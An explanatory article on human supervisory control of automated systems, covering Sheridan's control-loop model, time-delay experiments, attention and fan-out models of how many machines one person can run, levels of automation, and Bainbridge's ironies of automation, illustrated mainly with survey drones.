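# Human supervisory control of autonomous systems: the closed-loop model, its uses, and its known weaknesses

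## What human supervisory control is and how it differs from using a tool

In human supervisory control, a person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that runs a machine or process. The person sets the goal and can step in, while the computer does the moment-to-moment work. Supervisors in this sense include a farmer who marks a field on a tablet and lets a drone photograph it, an operator in a power plant control room, and a driver on a motorway while their car steers itself within its lane.

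Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced human supervisory control in a 1967 article on controlling a remote robot. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) ranks it among the most influential concepts in the study of how people and robots interact. The term comes from the way people supervise other people. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 US National Research Council workshop, explains the term by this analogy and gives two definitions of it.

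In the strict sense of supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer "closes a control loop" through sensors, effectors and the task. Effectors, or actuators, are the parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves. Closing the loop means measuring the result of an action and correcting the next action accordingly. In the broader sense, the computer doesn't have to make such corrections, as long as it condenses a mass of data into one integrated display or expands a short command into many detailed actions. For example, a garden sprinkler that runs for twenty minutes on command fits only the broad definition. It would fit the strict one if it measured the soil's moisture and stopped when the soil was wet enough.

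Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not know which of the two kinds is at work, because the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. This is a problem because only the first kind corrects its own errors.

Neither definition requires a sophisticated computer. In the simplest case in the workshop report, the "computer" is a few relays that close a lift's doors automatically, and the lift operator overrides them by pressing the "door open" button on seeing a passenger coming.

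The phrase "supervisory control" has two other uses. IEEE's *Supervisory Control* uses it for the industrial layer of plant controllers that gather measurements and send settings to drives and valves, as in SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. The mathematical "supervisory control theory" of discrete events is a method for constructing an automatic supervisor that restricts what a system can do, and it need not involve a person.

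### Once round the loop

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reproduces the standard diagram of supervisory control from Sheridan's 1992 book. The diagram has seven boxes, and each corresponds to something in the survey drone example.

The operator uses the controls, here a tablet, to mark the edge of the field and choose a flying height. The controls send these instructions to the computer, which drives the actuators, the motors that turn the propellers. The actuators act on the task, which is to carry a camera over the field in straight rows. Sensors (a satellite positioning receiver, gyroscopes and the camera) measure the result and send the measurements back to the computer. The computer uses them to generate the displays, which show a dot on a map, a battery percentage and sometimes a warning. The operator looks at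 the displays, which completes the loop.

Supervisory control has two loops. The inner loop runs from the computer to the actuators, the task, the sensors, and back to the computer. When a gust pushes the drone sideways, the gyroscopes register the tilt and the motors correct it within a fraction of a second, and the operator never learns of it. The outer loop runs from the person through the controls to the computer, and back through the displays. It runs only when the person looks at the displays or types a command, which may be every few seconds or every ten minutes.

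The inner loop keeps running whether or not the outer one does. This makes the arrangement useful, but it also creates a difficulty, because the operator knows about the field only what the sensors measure and what the designers chose to put on the screen. Sheridan and Hennessy say that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in such a system, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access. Their ideal display gives all the information that a particular decision needs and no more, but few designers can know in advance what that information is.

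Most real systems also divide the computer's work between two computers. One is beside the person, where it takes commands and may offer advice, and the other is at the task, where it runs the inner loop. This split lets one person supervise several machines, because one computer on the human side can serve many on the task side.

The diagram helps identify loose uses of the phrase "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to applying the phrase to AI systems that make or recommend decisions. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to act, whereas in a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to actuators. Wilson and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path, and that the phrase offers reassurance about them that nobody has tested. This seems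 right for an official who glances at a computed risk score, but it does not apply to every AI system. A coding agent that edits files, runs the program and reads the resulting errors before editing again closes a control loop in the strict sense, even if its only actuators are typed commands.

### From a hand drill to a machine nobody watches

A person using a hand drill controls it directly. Their own movements drive the bit continuously, with no computer or second loop involved, and they feel the bit bite, wander or break through with the same hands that do the work. But they must stay within arm's reach and attend to one hole at a time.

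A pilot flying a drone by joystick still controls it directly, but from a distance. The pilot can inspect a roof or a cliff face while standing safely on the ground, but cannot feel the forces acting on the drone. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes how the lack of feel hampered early remote handling. Raymond Goertz built the first remote arms for radioactive material in the 1940s and controlled them with on-off switches, which made them slow and awkward without any feel. He then joined the operator's handles to the arms with gears and cables. This let the operator feel forces and vibrations, but required staying close to the hazard until electrical links removed that limit.

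In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan divides "feel" into the net force on the hand, the pattern of pressure on the skin, and the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Operators of remote arms easily lose track of the arm's position and speed, particularly when they steer with a joystick and watch through a camera. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a similar "physical disconnection" among people who drive full-sized cars remotely.

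Even when a pilot flies a small drone by joystick, an onboard computer usually keeps it level, so the pilot only has to command a direction. Niemeyer and colleagues would call this shared control, which sits between direct control and supervisory control on a spectrum, and they note that practical systems often mix all three. Still, the pilot decides where the drone goes at every moment and cannot look away for long.

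Once the drone has instructions to survey the field by itself, the pilot can look away, which frees up time but removes continuous feedback. A pilot using a joystick sees a moving picture that responds to every thumb movement, while a supervisor sees a dot on a map. Supervision also works in places where direct control would fail. Mars rovers, for example, work from goals because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive.

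A person who does not have to steer a drone can, in principle, supervise several. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations, cites a US military research programme that considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, far more than anyone could steer individually. The paper also reports that US rules for small civil drones forbid one person to handle the controls of more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver, or to serve as pilot in command of more than one. The paper attributes the rule to the attention that direct control demands. But a pilot in command need not be handling the controls, so the rule also applies to someone supervising a self-flying survey drone.

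Suppose the drone leaves a box at the edge of the field every dawn, flies its rows and returns with nobody at a screen. The owner saves all the time that supervision would take, but can no longer notice a problem while it can still be corrected. This is full automation, and it falls outside human supervisory control because nobody receives information or adjusts anything while the machine works. Abbink and colleagues give the conveyor belt as an example of where full automation makes sense, because the surroundings are predictable and the consequences of a failure are acceptable. The boundary depends on practice as much as design. If a drone is designed to be supervised but its owner has stopped looking at the screen, that flight is unsupervised.

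### What the supervisor does

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, which follow one another in a cycle.

The first is to plan. Before take-off, the drone operator decides what the photographs are for, how much detail they need, how much wind is too much, and at what battery level the flight should end. The second is to instruct the computer by turning the plan into a boundary, a height, a speed and a battery reserve. Much can go wrong in this step. For example, if the operator plans to avoid the neighbour's greenhouse but forgets to exclude it from the boundary, the drone will follow the boundary as entered, even if that takes it over the greenhouse.

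The third function is to monitor. The operator watches the dot move along its rows and makes small corrections without stopping the survey, such as raising the height by a few metres. The fourth is to intervene in the automatic operation. If a low-flying helicopter appears, the operator halts the survey and orders the drone home, or takes the joystick and goes back to direct control. The workshop's participants saw a strain in this part of the job because people serve as the backup for situations that the automation cannot handle, which are the ones with the most uncertainty and the greatest room for error.

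The fifth is to learn. When the photographs from the eastern rows turn out blurred, the operator connects this with the afternoon wind and schedules the next survey for eight in the morning.

These functions run at different speeds. Feedback within monitoring is almost immediate, feedback between intervening and giving new instructions takes longer, and feedback between learning and the next plan may take days. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour over the whole cycle as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination.

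The list varies between sources. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening, and uses "programming" where the workshop report uses "instructing". Diagnosis is worth listing separately because an operator can see a change at once and still spend a minute working out what it means. If the drone slows down halfway along a row, the cause may be a headwind or a failing motor, and the right response depends on which.

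People who supervise AI coding agents seem to divide the work in yet another way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers at work and asked them to draw their own workflows. The result was seven stages, including waiting for the agent, reviewing its output, and fixing things by hand. The researchers had shown the developers Sheridan's five stages before they drew their workflows, so the overlap between the two lists is weak evidence that the five are natural divisions. The differences are more informative. For example, Sheridan's scheme has no separate stage for waiting.

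### Drones, cars and air traffic

The same boxes describe quite different jobs.

| Part of the loop | Survey drone | Driver assistance | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Drone operator | Driver | Controller |
| Controls | Tablet, with a joystick in reserve | Speed and distance buttons, wheel, pedals | Radio, text messages to the cockpit, keyboard |
| Computer | Tablet and flight computer | Steering and speed computer | Radar and flight-plan processing |
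| Actuators | Propeller motors | Steering motor, engine, brakes | Pilots and their autopilots |
| Task | Photograph the field in rows | Hold the lane, the speed and the gap ahead | Keep aircraft apart and moving |
| Sensors | Satellite positioning, gyroscopes, camera | Cameras, radar, wheel-speed sensors | Radar and position reports from aircraft |
| Displays | Map, battery level, warnings | Dashboard symbols, chimes | Radar screen, flight data, conflict alerts |

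The car fits the diagram, except that the driver also sees the road through the windscreen and feels the car move. The diagram leaves out this direct information, which the driver has little time to use. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a survey of the research, sorts the proposed remedies for drivers' wandering attention into six groups, the first of which is to avoid giving drivers this supervisory role.

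Air traffic control fits the model of supervisory control only loosely. Sheridan and Hennessy list vehicles, process plants and robots as applications, but MIT OpenCourseWare includes a session on air traffic control in a course on human supervisory control. The mismatch is in the actuator row, because a controller's computer does not fly the aircraft. It turns radar returns into a usable picture, which satisfies the broad definition. The controller then speaks to pilots, who can question an instruction, refuse it, or see something out of the window that the radar missed. Each pilot may in turn be supervising an autopilot. Sheridan's term began as a comparison with supervising human staff, which is close to what controllers actually do, so findings about controllers need care when applied to drone operators.

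### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness, one of two ideas that recur in nearly every study of supervisors, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The drone operator perceives that the battery is at 40 per cent, understands that this is low for a half-finished survey, and foresees that the drone will have to turn back before the last rows. A person can perceive what is happening without understanding it or foreseeing what comes next.

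Situation awareness is harder to measure than to define. One common technique is to ask people about the situation in the middle of a task. Cummings and colleagues report concerns that the questions may disrupt the work and that people who expect them may behave differently. The alternative is to have people rate their own awareness, but the ratings reflect how they judge themselves more than what they know. Researchers also dispute how closely situation awareness tracks performance, so a study that finds better awareness does not show that supervision improved.

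Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's limited time and attention. Cummings and colleagues plot performance against workload as a hump-shaped curve, with performance poor when there is too little to do, best at a moderate load, and poor again when there is too much. They adapt the curve from a 1908 law about arousal. Its axes have only labels such as "low" and "high", so it doesn't show where a particular person's peak lies. The peak depends on the task, the degree of automation, the pace of events, training, and experience, and finding it for a given job takes experiments.

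### Three ways to study a supervisor

Which experiments to trust was already in dispute in 1983. Sheridan and Hennessy report "serious controversy" over research methods and describe three approaches.

Studying real systems at work is the most realistic method, but researchers cannot stage an emergency in a working power plant, and no two plants are alike. Records are also limited. In one investigation of failures at nuclear plants, analysts had only four major events to study and needed nearly 120 hours to reconstruct the operators' decisions in each.

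Large simulations let researchers stage an emergency and record everything. However, scheduling a rare event makes it less rare, and people may respond to it differently. The experimenter also cannot hold the scenario constant, because each operator's actions change what happens next. Training newcomers on a realistic simulator can take weeks.

Small laboratory tasks are cheap and can isolate a single cause, but the simplification may remove whatever mattered. Workshop participants argued that university students, the usual volunteers, may be suitable for studies of basic perception and movement but hardly for studies of decision-making. One participant, Henk Stassen, estimated that a person typically needs at least 100 to 400 hours of practice before showing settled control strategies. On very simple tasks, most of the learning may be over within five hours. Some in the field thought the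 main benefit of laboratory studies was to educate the researchers.

The workshop recommended a sequence of methods rather than a single one. It advised starting with simple tasks to establish the basic picture, then using that picture to choose the few experiments worth running on simulators or in real facilities. It also advised against basing any design on laboratory results alone. The same reasoning supports considering theory and laboratory findings first, then studies with simulators and working professionals, then evidence from roads, fleets and accidents. With each step, the evidence becomes more realistic, but causes become harder to identify.

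## Theory and early experiments: delay, attention and the number of machines one person can supervise

The idea of supervisory control grew out of the 1960s problem of how a person on Earth could work a mechanical arm on the moon. Engineers already had remote arms and television cameras, but radio signals take time to travel. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) put the round trip at five to six seconds for a signal sent through a relay satellite. For that long after moving the handle, the operator still sees the arm where it was before.

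### Move and wait

An operator who ignores the delay soon overcorrects. Suppose the arm is ten centimetres to the left of a peg. The operator pushes the handle to the right, sees nothing happen, and pushes further. By the time the picture shows this movement, the arm is well past the peg, so the operator pulls it back, again too far. The swings can grow instead of dying out, which engineers call instability. Instability can occur in any control loop where corrections come too late, and some engineers had thought it would make remote handling over long distances impossible.

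Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the operator's handle and a simple remote hand that could move in two directions and grasp. Without any instruction, most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a move, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. Each move is open-loop, meaning the operator makes it without feedback. The operator closes the loop only during the pauses, and so never corrects an error that is already out of date.

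People followed the strategy so regularly that Ferrell could predict how long a delayed task would take from trials with no delay at all:

time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × length of delay)

If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and needs 8 waits of 3.5 seconds with it, the delayed task should take 20 + 8 × 3.5 = 48 seconds. The number of waits depends on the difficulty of the movement, which Ferrell measured as the logarithm of the ratio of distance to permitted error. Moving an object 16 centimetres to within 1 centimetre gives a ratio of 16. Halving the permitted error or doubling the distance doubles the ratio, so either change should add about the same number of waits.

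Ferrell's remote hand was rudimentary, so Black, a master's student of Sheridan's at MIT, repeated the test with a conventional arm. It had six degrees of freedom, enough to put an object in any position at any angle. Three students who had never worked such an arm practised for four and a half hours each. They then stacked one block on another, moved a peg between two holes, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easier and a harder size. Drapes hid the arm, so the students had to watch it on television. To delay the picture, Black ran one video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the picture, and the second played it back 3.5 seconds later, when the tape reached it. Each student did every task in both sizes ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

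All three students moved and waited, again without being told to. The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it, though this multiple depends on the length of the delay. When Black plotted average time against the average number of waits, the points fell close to a straight line, as Ferrell's rule predicts. This is partly guaranteed, because every wait adds at least 3.5 seconds to the total time. Each wait added slightly more than the delay itself, so the 48 seconds in the example above is probably a little low.

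The delay did most harm where the work had to be precise. Final positioning took up a larger share of the total time with the delay than without it. With the plate, the size of the hole clearly affected positioning time when Black added the delay, but made little difference without it. The students also had to hold the handle still while they waited, and even breathing could move it. They could not feel the arm, so they sometimes pressed its jaws against the table hard enough to jam them, and could waste several delay periods before they noticed.

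Letting the operator feel the forces on the arm does not solve this problem. Sheridan explains that continuous force feedback makes the loop unstable when it arrives late on the hand that is steering. A predictor display works better. It draws a stick-figure arm over the delayed picture and moves it immediately to show where the real arm should end up, so the operator can make several moves with some confidence before stopping to check. The operator waits less often but still has to direct every movement.

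### Closing the loop at the far end

In Ferrell's rule, physics sets the length of the delay and the job largely sets the time it would take without one, so the main way to save time is to reduce the number of waits. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the far end that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. If the arm can feel for the hole and correct its own position, the fast inner loop never crosses the radio link. The operator sends one command and waits once to see the result. In the example, this cuts the number of waits from eight to one and the total time from 48 seconds to 23.5, provided the computer works as fast as the operator would have.

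Sheridan points out that the arrangement can help even without a delay, because an arm that is about to drop something or hit an obstacle may need to react faster than a distant operator can.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea at MIT with a simulated arm. Operators used knobs and switches to steer a pair of jaws on a screen, pick up a block and fit it into a slot. They could also use three short programs for the delicate parts. One grasped and lifted the block, another searched for the slot, and the third lowered the block and let go. Two operators, D.B. and K.C., tried the task with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds. Each figure below is an average over at least ten successful runs.

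| Operator and delay | Without programs | With all three programs |
|---|---|---|
| D.B., no delay | 90 seconds, 20.0 commands | 140 seconds, 18.7 commands |
| K.C., no delay | 91 seconds, 22.0 commands | 129 seconds, 17.1 commands |
| D.B., 12.8 seconds | 260 seconds, 32.2 commands; in a later repeat, 210 seconds, 30.3 commands | 207 seconds, 20.5 commands |
| K.C., 12.8 seconds | 230 seconds, 24.2 commands | 286 seconds, 16.4 commands |

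With the long delay, the programs cut the number of commands by about a third. Both operators found the task much easier and seemed less strained, and D.B. objected to working without the programs again. But the programs did not clearly save time. D.B. was about as fast in the later runs without programs, and K.C. was slower with them. When there was no delay, the task took about 50% longer with the programs, which irritated both operators.

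The operators still waited after each program to see whether it had worked, and wanted an occasional look while it was running, although McCandlish had thought the programs might eliminate the waiting. Two people are too few to settle how much time such programs save. McCandlish had also told them to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry, so the test favoured a saving in commands over a saving in time. Still, the result shows that the paper calculation left out the time spent checking. A computer at the far end removes the need to wait between corrections, but the supervisor still has a reason to check, and each check takes at least one full delay.

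### How often to look

Operators can check on a machine without a continuous picture. In some of McCandlish's runs, the operator saw a still image for 0.6 seconds every 4.2 seconds, with a blank screen in between. One newcomer averaged 176 seconds with these snapshots and 140 with moving glimpses of the same length, but did the snapshot runs first and may have improved with practice. D.B. and K.C. did about equally well with either. If brief looks are enough for one machine, the operator can spend the time between them on another, and the question becomes how often each machine needs a look.

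According to communication theory, reconstructing a fluctuating signal requires at least two samples for every cycle of its fastest fluctuation. If a needle swings back and forth at most once every 20 seconds, an observer must therefore look at it at least every 10 seconds. If each look takes half a second, ten such instruments take up half of the observer's time and twenty take up all of it. This calculation is crude, because a supervisor usually wants to know only whether a reading is safe, which can take fewer looks than tracking every movement.

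Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, compared simple theories of this kind with the behaviour of trained observers. They recorded how often people looked at an instrument, for how long, and where they looked next, and judged that the results strongly supported the theories. They then proposed two untested extensions, which they advised using with caution. In the first, the time until the next look depends on the last reading. A driver with half a tank of fuel, for example, can wait longer before checking the gauge again than one with a nearly empty tank. The second treats attention as a queue, in which demands that arrive together must wait because a person deals with them one at a time.

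Researchers already disagreed about whether people attend to only one thing at a time. As evidence that they do, Senders and colleagues cite older reaction-time data in which people took 187 milliseconds to respond when only one signal was possible and 622 milliseconds when it could be any of ten. They also report the psychologist Donald Hebb's objection that people can argue while driving a car, and reply that rapid switching is easy to mistake for doing two things at once. The dispute matters less for supervising machines on separate displays, because the eyes can read only one display at a time.

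Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, gave a procedure for calculating the best interval between looks, as distinct from how often people actually look. The procedure assumes that the supervisor resets the controls as well as possible after every look. Before each look, the supervisor estimates the likely value of the information, given what is already known about the process.

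A much simpler calculation than Sheridan's shows the trade-off. Suppose each look causes a loss of *c* by taking time from other work. Suppose also that the settings go out of date, so that the loss per second grows by *a* for every second since the last look. With *T* seconds between looks, the average loss per second is *c*/*T* + *aT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*a*). If *c* is 8 and *a* is 0.01, the best interval is 40 seconds. If *c* is four times as large, the best interval only doubles, to 80 seconds. So a supervisor who becomes much busier should look less often, but not in proportion.

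People do not keep to the best interval exactly. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly wandering signal at their own pace and compared them with the optimal strategy. The participants tended to avoid predicting far ahead, even when that was optimal. If supervisors have the same habit, they will check more often than they need to, which takes little time with one machine but a good deal with ten.

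### Choosing what to do next

The sampling models deal with what a supervisor looks at, but a supervisor must also choose which job to do, often without time for all of them. Sheridan and Tulga, in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, represented this choice as a computer game, designed with aircraft pilots in mind. Blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline. A block's height showed its value, and its width showed how much work was left. The player worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor beside it, which shrank the block and earned points. A block that reached the deadline disappeared, along with any points not yet earned from it.

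Three people played for 400 seconds under each set of conditions. At the baseline they earned about 93 per cent of the available value. When the blocks moved two and a half times as fast, they still earned 89 per cent. Halving the rate at which they could work through a block cut the figure to 65 per cent. When blocks arrived more often, the share fell to 80 per cent, but the players' total rose slightly because there was more to earn. They therefore did better than at the baseline when judged by the work they finished, but worse when judged by the work they missed, and judging any overloaded supervisor involves the same choice of measure.

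For comparison, Sheridan and Tulga wrote a program that worked out the best order for all the blocks in view, began on the first, and recalculated whenever a new block appeared. It did only slightly better than the human players. Under some conditions the program improved when it gave a little less weight to later steps in its plan. If there is just enough time to finish a minor job before starting an important one, a program that plans only for the jobs in view will do the minor job first. If a second important job then appears, there may be time for only one of the important jobs. Sheridan and Tulga concluded that a person who has too much to do and keeps getting new jobs with short deadlines should mostly do the most important job first and not plan far ahead.

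*Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control* (Tulga and Sheridan, 1980) reported that a model of this kind, with limits on reaction time and planning ahead, fit players' behavior reasonably well. The players may not have been calculating the optimum, since a rule of thumb such as "most valuable first" would often pick the same block. The fit also does not establish whether teaching people the best rule would help.

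Sheridan (1983), in *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management*, reports that players of the block game rated their workload higher as demands rose, but only until they could no longer keep up. Their ratings then fell, as though they had stopped worrying about the jobs they were missing. A low rating can therefore come from a supervisor who has plenty of time or from one who has given up, and only a measure of performance can distinguish the two. In a later experiment with the same game, the ratings followed how often new blocks appeared, not how fast the blocks moved or how quickly the player could clear them.

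Sheridan's summary also casts some doubt on the hump-shaped curve of performance against workload. Verplank, a student in the laboratory, looked for the hump in simulated driving, expecting a moderate load to sustain performance best. On average, people steered best when there was no disturbance to correct, and some results suggested that their performance deteriorated most at intermediate difficulty. They were controlling the simulated vehicle directly, so the results do not rule out a hump for supervisors, but designers cannot assume that giving an idle supervisor more to do will help.

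### Fan-out

Researchers studying ground robots combined looking and acting into a single estimate of how many machines one person can run, which they called fan-out. Calculating it requires measuring neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to serve it.

Suppose each machine runs well for 120 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. After serving one machine, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again. That is long enough to serve four others. Counting the machine that the operator served first, the total is five:

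fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

In this ideal rota the operator is busy for all 150 seconds of every cycle, with no time to read a message or think about the mission as a whole. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) cites earlier research that puts the practical limit on how long an operator can be busy at 70 per cent of operating time. That would leave 105 seconds for service in each cycle, enough for three machines and half of a fourth.

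Their own objection to the formula is that it leaves out the time machines spend waiting. They distinguish three kinds of wait, all from the machine's side:

- **Interaction wait.** A drone that has lost its route circles while the operator works out a new one and enters it.
- **Queue wait.** A drone needs help, but the operator is busy with another.
- **Wait from lost situation awareness.** A drone needs help, and the operator has not noticed.

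Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so Mitchell and colleagues add only the other two:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

If these two waits total 30 seconds per service, the number of machines one person can supervise in the example falls from five to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

The unnoticed wait can last from seconds to minutes, depending on how the machine goes wrong. It is easy to see that a robot has stopped, but if a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope takes it a little further off course every minute, the screen may never show a distinct change. In Mitchell and colleagues' simulation with four drones, unnoticed waits made up most of the total waiting time.

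The corrected formula counts every second that a machine waits as a second of the operator's time. That is right if the operator spends the 30-second wait working out which drone has a problem and what it was doing, since no other machine gets served meanwhile. It is wrong when a machine is simply queuing, because the operator is busy serving another machine and the formula has already counted that work. The result of three machines is therefore better understood as reflecting a penalty for waiting than as a strict count of the operator's hours. An employer who does not mind machines standing idle for a while could give one person more than three. But for a drone that must reach a place at a set time, or one that is running out of fuel, waiting may itself mean failure.

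### When machines do not take turns

A more serious weakness of the basic formula is that its answer of five holds only if the machines need help in strict rotation, each one just as the operator finishes with the last. In practice, requests for help bunch together, as Senders and colleagues anticipated when they turned to queueing theory.

In a standard queueing calculation, neglect and interaction times keep the same averages, 120 and 30 seconds, but vary at random, following exponential distributions. With five machines, each now waits an average of about 37 seconds for the operator, who is still idle a fifth of the time. With three machines, the average wait falls to about 14 seconds. Idle time therefore doesn't mean the operator can take on another machine, because the operator can't save it for when several machines need attention at once.

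Even this calculation treats the machines' problems as independent. A storm, a lost radio link or a failed set of traffic lights can stop a whole fleet of drones or robotaxis at once. If all five machines in the example need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits two minutes. With fifty machines, it would wait almost 25 minutes. Longer neglect times raise the fan-out on an ordinary day but do not shorten this queue. To cope with it, the machines must be able to wait safely or the operator must have colleagues to call on.

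The two measurements also affect each other. The longer an operator leaves a machine alone, the more there is to catch up on when it needs help. If better automation doubles the neglect time to 240 seconds, the formula gives nine machines. But if the operator then needs 60 seconds to understand and fix each problem, because the easy ones no longer arise, the answer is still five. Neglect time also depends on the standard someone sets for acceptable work. A survey drone that may stray ten metres from its row can go unattended for longer than an identical drone that may stray only one.

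These models are most useful for ruling out unworkable plans. If a machine needs a minute of attention after every two minutes of work, one person can keep at most three running without delays, so designers can reject a plan for ten without building a simulator. The models also help designers choose between remedies, since a clearer alarm shortens the time a machine waits for the operator to notice a problem, but not the time it waits while the operator is busy with other machines. The inputs, however, have to be measured for each job. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work in which navy personnel managed up to twelve simulated missiles that needed no help with flying, and expect the number to be lower for drones, which do more kinds of work and need more guidance. To find the number for a particular job, researchers have to time real operators as they notice problems, catch up on the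 situation and fix them, with the full set of machines running. An interaction time from tests with one machine leaves out the extra time an operator needs after switching from another.

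## Theory: how to divide the work between person and machine

How long a machine occupies its operator depends partly on how much of each decision the designers left to the operator. The best-known scale for describing this division comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. The scale has eight levels between a person who gets no help and a computer that ignores the person, whereas many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not.

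### Ten levels, one decision

Suppose a survey drone is in the air when a warning arrives of a storm on its planned route. Who chooses the new route differs at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | After the storm warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out a new route and enters it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every route the battery allows |
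| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route, which the operator may use or ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone turns when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The drone turns after 60 seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" |
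| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone turns, and a message reports the new route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The drone turns, and the operator finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The drone turns, and the software determines whether to report it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone turns, whatever the operator does |

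Management by consent ends at level 5 and management by exception begins at level 6. If the operator does nothing, the drone keeps to its old route and flies into the storm at levels up to 5, but turns at level 6. From level 7 on, the operator can no longer veto the turn in advance and can at most order another turn afterwards.

So an inattentive operator does harm in different cases under the two rules. Under consent, the harm comes when the computer's suggestion is right and nobody approves it. Under exception, it comes when the suggestion is wrong and nobody vetoes it. Suppose that operators judge every suggestion correctly if they look at it in time, and that the computer is right with probability *p*. Exception is then the better rule when

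*p* × cost of missing a right action > (1 − *p*) × cost of taking a wrong one

If the computer picks a sound route 95 per cent of the time, exception (acting unless the operator objects) is better than consent (waiting for approval) unless a wrong turn does more than 19 times as much harm as flying into the storm. A wrong action by a missile battery such as Patriot, whose automatic mode can fire unless the crew intervenes, may well do that much more harm than a failure to act. How often the operator fails to look does not affect which rule is better, because it scales the expected harm under both rules equally. But this assumes that people look equally often under both rules, and an operator who has to approve every route probably looks more often than one who can let them pass.

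The time allowed for a veto matters as much as the right to one. Suppose five drones receive the storm warning together and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each new route. With a 60-second limit, the operator can check only two routes, and the other three drones turn unchecked. Level 6 is usually described as giving the person a "restricted time to veto". Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table, in which the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". A system with too short a limit, like the one above, can meet the usual description of level 6 without meeting the original.

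### A separate level for each stage

Getting the forecast, working out which drones it affects, choosing a route and flying it are different jobs, and a computer may be good at one and bad at another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into the four stages of acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each with its own level of automation.

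The drone's software could be built in two ways. In the first, the computer fetches the forecast, draws the storm's likely path over the map and lets the operator choose the route, which the drone then flies unaided. Automation is high at every stage except deciding. In the second, the computer chooses a route and asks for approval, but shows no weather. This is management by consent, level 5 on the ten-level scale, yet the operator has nothing to judge the route by, so the approval is close to a formality. The first design gives the operator a real choice because it automates the stages that supply the information needed to make one.

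Under the model, designers should also evaluate each proposed level of automation. They should first consider its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. If this reveals a problem, they can change the level at one stage without changing the others.

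Raising the level of automation reduces some of the problems on that list and worsens others. If the level is too high, operators may check less often, lose track of what is happening and get out of practice. Experiments with professionals have tested whether they then recover worse from a failure. If the level is too low, operators have more work than they can do in time, and machines have to wait for their attention.

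*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes intermediate levels of automation as a proposed way of keeping the operator involved. However, these levels can also combine the disadvantages of manual control and full automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer's help made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer gave them extra work.

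### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her five-page paper is the most influential case against assuming that automation removes human error. Its main argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest.
2. The rest includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
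3. People are bad at watching for rare faults.
4. Taking over needs skill and knowledge that fade, or never form, without practice.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is wrong, so it needs more skill than ordinary operation.

If all five hold, a more advanced system may depend more on its operator while preparing that operator less. Bainbridge calls this ironic because designers often automate in the belief that people are unreliable.

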